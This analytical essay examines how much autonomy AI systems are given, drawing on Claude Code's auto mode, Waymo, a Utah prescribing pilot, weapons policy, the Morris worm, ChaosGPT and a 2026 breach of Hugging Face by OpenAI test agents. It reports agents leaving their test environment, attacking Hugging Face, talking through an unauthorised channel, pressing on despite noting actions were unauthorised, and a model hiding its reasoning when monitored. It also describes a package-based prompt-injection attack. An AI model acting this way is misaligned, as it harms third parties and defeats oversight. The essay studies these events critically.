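In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for new sessions by individual subscribers and small teams. In this mode, a checking program reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. In late October the company began extending it to most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change by arguing that users had come to approve requests out of habit. They approved 97 per cent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

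A high approval rate might only mean that most requests were harmless, so Anthropic commissioned an experiment. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

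The testers might have taken more care if they had been protecting their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. But even a fair amount of bias would not erase the difference between 13.6 and 89 per cent. The rebuttal assumes that developers would never remove the safeguard of human approval, but Anthropic removed it for most users, partly on the ground that it was not working. The result also means that people who worry about autonomy cannot assume that restoring the approval button would make anyone safer.

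The programmer Simon Willison accepts this argument but is less confident than Anthropic. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the checker still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also describes an attack he doubts any checker could stop, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some files with a second package, which steals data. His remedy is to run agents where they cannot reach anything valuable. This limits their operational autonomy and does not depend on anyone paying attention.

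In one of Anthropic's examples of blocked actions, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The danger came from carrying out an assigned task by far too broad a means, which is a problem of operational autonomy. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress.

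### Cars, prescriptions and weapons

Software companies tolerate mistakes because they can usually undo them. Where mistakes can injure people, the authorities have more say in how much a machine may do alone.

Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and by Waymo's analysis they have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from all the state's freeways. According to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), Waymo then stopped freeway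 rides in its other markets too, but it continued testing there with trained staff behind the wheel and kept offering rides on city streets.

The California DMV banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways after several attempts to fix their problems in construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that similar incidents in April and May led Waymo to pause freeway rides and then recall nearly 3,900 cars. The November incidents happened despite those corrections and an earlier restriction. Waymo must now show the DMV that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return to freeways.

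Utah began more cautiously in October 2026, when it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check a weekly sample.

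A company under competitive pressure might let review decay in the same way, from checking everything to checking a sample, but Utah fixed the stages in advance and restricted what the system could prescribe at every stage. Reviewing five hundred patients is enough to reveal common mistakes. If one prescription in a hundred were seriously wrong, the reviewers would have a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the rate were one in a thousand, they would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none, which is probably acceptable for acne creams.

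US military policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

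Anthropic has refused to supply its present models for fully autonomous weapons. In a post of 25 November that NDTV Profit reprinted, Amodei wrote that he had risked the company's future by refusing, "even in the face of legal sanctions". This is the best example of a developer withholding autonomy from AI at real risk to itself. But the refusal does not settle whether such weapons will exist, because by his account no other AI company has done the same, and he stood by an earlier remark that democracies might one day need them.

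| System | What it may do without a person's approval | Who can stop it | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Edit files, run commands and use other programs, sometimes for hours | The user, or the checking program | Manual approval returns after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session |
| Anthropic's research agents | Most of a research task, from a brief instruction | Staff, or the monitoring program | People still supervise all the work measured |
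| Waymo's taxis | Carry passengers on city streets | The company and state regulators | No freeway rides for now |
| Nolla Health's prescribing system | Prescribe for acne once it has treated 100 patients | Physicians and the state | A short list of skin treatments, with later checks |
| Autonomous weapons under US policy | Select and attack targets once activated | Operators, if the design includes an override | Senior review, which officials can waive |

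In every row of the table, people have granted operational autonomy but not goal autonomy. The claim that people would never let machines act unsupervised is therefore false, but the claim that they would not give machines aims of their own has held up. The table also contains many limits, and a sceptic can make a better argument from those.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made that argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They combine both rebuttals while avoiding most of the older mistakes. Their argument does not require AI to stop improving, and they do not predict that people will refuse to let it act.

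Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits have to change. Factory owners got little benefit from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised work. Adoption is slowest where errors are dangerous. An American company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if laboratories invent new methods quickly.

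Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms and regulators have good reasons to keep people in control, because unreliable systems lose money and attract lawsuits. Control can include audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and rules that give a system access only to what it needs, so a person doesn't have to approve every action. They also reply to the example of the paper-clip machine. If a robot were sent to a shop for paper clips as quickly as possible and took the instruction literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paper clips. Its owner would then switch it off and have it redesigned, so a machine with that defect would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

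Waymo fits this account well. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Google started the project in 2009 and that, seventeen years later, the taxis operate in 15 American metropolitan areas. When the taxis drove into construction zones, a regulator used its power to stop them, and the company went further than the order required. Utah fits even better, since officials loosened supervision only as evidence accumulated. In both cases, people gave a machine operational autonomy and kept the ability to take it back.

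The freeway case also shows a weakness in the reply to the paper-clip machine, which is that small failures come first. Waymo's cars had driven many millions of miles and still had a dangerous defect, and a recall did not fix it. California could learn this from incidents and still act, because nobody was hurt and the cars did not resist the ban. A system that could do irreversible damage the first time it failed would not leave time for a second correction. The reply also holds only if a system behaves in important jobs as it did in minor ones, which is doubtful for models that can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

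People have given AI systems autonomy much faster in programming than in driving. At Anthropic, Claude's share of new code rose from a few per cent to over 90 per cent in about nineteen months, and the default for subscribers changed from human approval to automatic checking in about eighteen months. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that programming is a special case. In Anthropic's February study, it accounted for nearly half of what agents did, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can test an agent's work within minutes, whereas a lawyer may need as much skill to check a contract as to write one.

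But the warnings about superintelligence depend heavily on this special case, because AI research is largely programming. An AI company can hand its own research to agents using only its own staff and computers, without persuading hospitals to change their routines or waiting for a state to issue permits. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic went from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, while most organisations elsewhere were still deciding what to do with AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the profits from a superintelligent system, but it would not stop a company from building one. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" is therefore about a different event from the one in the timescale rebuttal.

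Slow adoption could still reduce the danger, since a superintelligent system would directly control less while people ran the power stations, banks and armies. How long this would delay the worst outcomes depends on what the system could do through the internet.

Regulators also have less power over what happens inside a laboratory. California could restrict Waymo because the company needs a permit to operate. Amodei has asked for a law that would let authorities halt the training or internal use of a dangerous model, which suggests they don't clearly have that power now. Commercial incentives are mixed. A company has reason to monitor its agents because it loses money if they wreck its training runs, but it gains if they build the next model sooner. Anthropic has so far increased both the work it gives agents and its monitoring of them.

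### Handing over tasks and handing over government

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Altman said that if curing cancer meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future", AI had "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither named Anthropic, but three days later Axios reported that many people there accepted the idea of a handover. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the Axios report, which described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will hand over authority and should do so safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains Claude to preserve human control.

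Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called government by AI a terrible idea, even if AI made better decisions, for the same reason that he rejects autocracy. He distinguished this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. His view of automation was "mixed" because he thought it would save many lives but could also destroy jobs, and people might not be able to trust AI safety research done by AI.

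The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. In a February interview with The New York Times, he had said of life-and-death decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That is compatible with his distinction if he meant tasks such as driving. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. Although he was not recommending this, the prediction is hard to reconcile with confidence that people will stay in charge.

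His distinction is similar but not identical to the one between operational and goal autonomy. A government could assign an AI to run the tax system or allocate hospital beds, then keep adding similar tasks. People would have set every goal, but AI would still make most public decisions. Amodei accepts that many cases are hard and thinks no single authority should decide them.

He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while selling much the same products as everyone else. The evidence supports him on this point. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has an automatic review mode similar to Claude Code's and a mode that gives it full access to the user's computer. The executives disagree publicly about who should govern, but they all sell AI systems that can operate autonomously.

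### Limits on AI that builds AI

In the same post, Amodei says Anthropic does not think it will be safe to let Claude build successive frontier models (those among the most capable of their time) unless people meaningfully supervise or understand the work. In September, Amodei (2026) had said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help, was starting to happen across the industry and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

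A sceptic can reasonably count this in favour of the rebuttal, since the head of a leading laboratory has named a kind of autonomy that he thinks unsafe. But he has not said where unsafe autonomy begins. Anthropic states in its stock-market filing that each new version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", and it reports no measured area in which people have left the process entirely. A great deal of the work could be automated while people remain involved. According to the rebuttal, machines will be safe because nobody would consider granting such autonomy, whereas Amodei thinks companies may need rules to keep them from drifting into it.

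Anthropic has begun testing one such rule on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next one more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work if it is safe enough to use internally. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law to make such waits 60 to 90 days and let a regulator extend them. The wait gives researchers time to study a new model before it helps develop its successor. Two weeks is a short time to find rare or concealed behaviour, and the rule does more to delay Claude's work on its successor than to reduce it.

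### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter about the same problem. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, gives the full text, which 1,224 people had signed. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means for a slowdown, in case people wanted one later, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

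The signatories are not a representative sample. When there were 1,095 names from the three largest groups, a count based on LinkedIn profiles put them at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. But they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. People in those positions know what their companies are under pressure to do. Their description matches the case of the insurance firms that drop review because their rivals might, except that the AI companies are handing over the development of AI itself.

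The signatories, who were developers themselves, asked for a way to hold back together because they thought none of them could do it alone. Their request is evidence against the prediction that developers can be relied on to hold back. It is also evidence that many developers would like to, which the rebuttal's critics sometimes forget.

Companies have since shown that they can slow down somewhat on their own. OpenAI paused some training after the break-in at Hugging Face, and in November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while continuing smaller research. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. So a company near the front can resist the pressure that the letter describes, at least for a few weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls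 stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

The industry disagrees about who should set the pace of AI development. When Amodei called for regulation in September, Altman and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, replied that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Without such rules, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, which can drop it.

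## Incidents in which programs were set loose or acted without permission

The autonomy rebuttal implies that nobody will let a dangerous program loose, including students, pranksters, careless testers and the heads of AI companies. Three cases since 1988 test this prediction.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell when he wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wrote it to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. He wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at MIT, to hide that it came from Cornell.

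Morris had tried to limit the number of copies. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there, and if so it normally moved on. But he worried that programmers would protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He also expected copies to disappear when people shut their computers down, which they did every week or two. Once nearly every computer has a copy, the number stops growing only if each copy makes no more than about seven checks before a shutdown removes it. If a copy lasts ten days, that is less than one check a day. Morris underestimated the number of checks, and machines around the country crashed or froze.

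Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm had reached universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with it cost each of them between $200 and more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris of a federal crime. He got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, a sentence that the computer scientist Gene Spafford (1994) describes as outside the federal guidelines. On appeal, Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage. The court ruled that they only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation.

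So someone has already given a program the ability to replicate, and for a fairly public-spirited reason. Morris also made the worm hard to remove, because one that other programmers could easily stop would not have demonstrated much. The worm clogged the network, so the instructions for stopping it did not reach the people who needed them in time. This counts against Hawkins's assurance that people can always switch a network off. A defender of the rebuttal can fairly reply that the worm was a fixed program with no intelligence, and that the makers of a powerful AI would take more care than a student. But Morris was a skilled programmer who thought about the danger and took precautions, and he still got one number wrong.

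### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 a user of Auto-GPT, a free program that let OpenAI's models plan and carry out tasks by themselves, gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and attaining immortality. The Quint's *There's an AI bot named ChaosGPT* reports that the user had first switched on a "continuous mode", despite a warning that the program might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

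VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article about a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and planned a post about it to attract followers. It asked a second AI agent to research weapons, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it, failed, and went back to searching. By then, its only effect on the world was two posts to an account with 19 followers.

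The user, who may well have been joking, let an agent act unsupervised and gave it about the worst goal imaginable while the software was still new. The episode is evidence about how people use AI, but not that AI was dangerous in 2023. The agent had no goal autonomy, but a competent agent with the same goal would still have been dangerous.

ChaosGPT was harmless because it was bad at its task and the second agent refused to help. Agents have since become far more capable. Refusals protect people only while developers leave them in place, and in July 2026 OpenAI had reduced them for a test.

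### The breach of Hugging Face

During that test, which measured how well OpenAI's models could attack software, AI agents left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the activity. An independent review found that the incident was much larger than people had first believed. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the company over six days, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel.

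OpenAI took a long time to notice. The table combines its account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity causes an outage; security staff make repairs, and testing later resumes |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it, without knowing whose |
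| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

The alert came nine days after the attack began and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May. The victim had published an account of the attack three days before OpenAI, which was running the agents, noticed anything. OpenAI that week resembled Wiener's slow operator, who has a working off switch but does not know when to use it. The company already had programs that monitor what models write as they reason, but it had not run them on these tests. It later found that the current version of these programs would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

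The outage in early July is also relevant to the argument that people will step in at natural checkpoints. It gave staff a reason to stop and investigate, but those who dealt with it did not know why what another team had seen in May mattered. They fixed the damage, and the tests continued.

### Was this autonomy granted or acquired?

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the description of an AI acting on its own. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said in an article carried by The Korea Times, adding that the system had followed its instructions. OpenAI's later findings support his point about the safeguards. When OpenAI tested models with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. That is a very large effect, even though a company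 that ran a hundred times as many agents would lose the gain.

Cools is less convincing about the instructions. The agents were told to find complex ways of attacking a test target, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Some agents noted the difference in their reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because of the goal. Another called the group's actions "clearly unethical" and took no part.

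Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told the same reporter that this was "the highest level of autonomy" yet seen in a cyberattack by a language model. The choice of Hugging Face as a target particularly surprised him. He compared the test to telling a student to find out how bad a person he can be, locking him in a room for the weekend, and coming back to find him gone. The comparison also supports Cools, since a person gave the student that order and then left him unsupervised.

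A columnist at TechCentral.ie rejects any talk of autonomy. He says that language models cannot decide anything, and that the breach showed "absolutely appalling information security" of a kind routine throughout industry. Bad security explains how the agents got out of one company and into another, but not why they tried. If security is as bad everywhere as he says, agents that try will often succeed, so it matters more that they don't try.

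OpenAI granted the agents some of their autonomy, and they acquired the rest themselves. OpenAI let them act without approval of each step, reduced their refusals and left its monitors off. Nobody gave them internet access, a way to talk to each other or the aim of breaking into Hugging Face. They pursued these as instrumental goals, to complete their task. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" fits these goals quite well, except that no programmer had specified the rules that produced them. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training, where models had been rewarded for similar cheating and had come to do it more often.

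The difficulty of the test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. LeCun had pointed out that a robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee, but these agents could not complete the tasks they were given and rarely gave up.

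OpenAI's fuller account in August weakens Kaplan's argument that the incident shows machines do not form their own goals. Most of the agents kept attacking after they had the right answer, often for days, because they wrongly believed the marking program would also check how they had found it. Others stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might help the group. One agent paused over whether an action was authorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. No person assigned the aims that agents picked up from each other, so this is closer to goal autonomy than anything in the products companies sell. But it all grew out of a test that people had set, and it is still far from a machine inventing its own purpose.

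eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* says Anthropic and Meta have also reported similar events, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds Britain's AI Security Institute. The causes differed. In one of Anthropic's cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* (2026), the model wrote that it was fairly confident the internet it was using was simulated, but a contractor had left it connected to the real one. This was a setup failure that a more careful contractor would have prevented.

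### Taking autonomy back

The response to these events supports the sceptics in one respect, because OpenAI withdrew much of the autonomy it had allowed. It shut down the research model behind the breach and locked away its files. It also paused the use of its leading models in research that could run code or reach the internet, at what OpenAI calls "great cost". In August it announced a two-week pause in some training, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as its first over safety. The company told reporters that the breach was not the only reason for its new safeguards, since it had also rated a forthcoming model a critical cybersecurity risk.

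On 20 September, in a separate event, a research agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, reports that an automatic alert came within 15 minutes and that human reviewers were notified three minutes later, whereas detection had taken nine days in July. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed to stop the agent.

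OpenAI then banned live internet access in the training of its frontier models. Agents that need to practise browsing now use a stored copy of web pages. The company had already cut most connections after July and kept a few for purposes such as logging, but Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that test agents got some internet access through "almost every one of these services". In November the company added a central system to stop research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order and blocks all such output if the system itself breaks down. A person or monitoring program still has to notice the problem and give the order.

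These measures show that a company can take autonomy back, at least from agents that run on its own computers and do not prevent it from doing so. Morris could not do the same once his worm had spread to other people's machines. The restrictions are also voluntary, and the ban on internet access may be temporary. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the ban until better safeguards justify wider access but has not described those safeguards.

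Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked them for information and was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales but exempts research activities, so the case may depend on whether poor risk assessment during internal research breaks the law. The American rule under which Morris was convicted would be hard to apply here because he intended his program to enter other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that.

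### What incident reports cannot show

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Neither figure is a rate, so they don't show how often agents misbehave. The count of incidents also rises when people search harder, so an increase in reports need not mean that misconduct has increased.

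Two organisations have published the number of runs they examined. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. The AI Security Institute reviewed 122 runs and found 19 forbidden actions in 10 of them, or about one run in 12. The institute's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, but the two reviews measured different things. According to IT Brief UK, the institute traced its case to a single difficult challenge in which the agents had live internet access, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got out of an environment meant to contain it, and most of its runs probably offered no easy way out. Neither rate is a sound basis for predicting how agents will behave in ordinary office work.

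Some incidents also go unnoticed. In Anthropic's cases, two of the affected companies detected nothing until Anthropic told them. Even a thorough investigation covers only what investigators get to see. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes both the missed warning in May and the six days after the break-in, when agents were moving further into OpenAI's own network.

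The reports also don't show what a more capable system would do in the same position. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess about future systems, though not an unreasonable one. The agents in July wrote their plans in plain words, and OpenAI's claim that its monitors would have caught them depends on that. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can fill its written reasoning with unrelated text while working out a correct answer. In tests of destructive behaviour, it concealed much of its thinking, most of all when it had information that someone was monitoring it. Yet its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so more capable systems do not always misbehave more.
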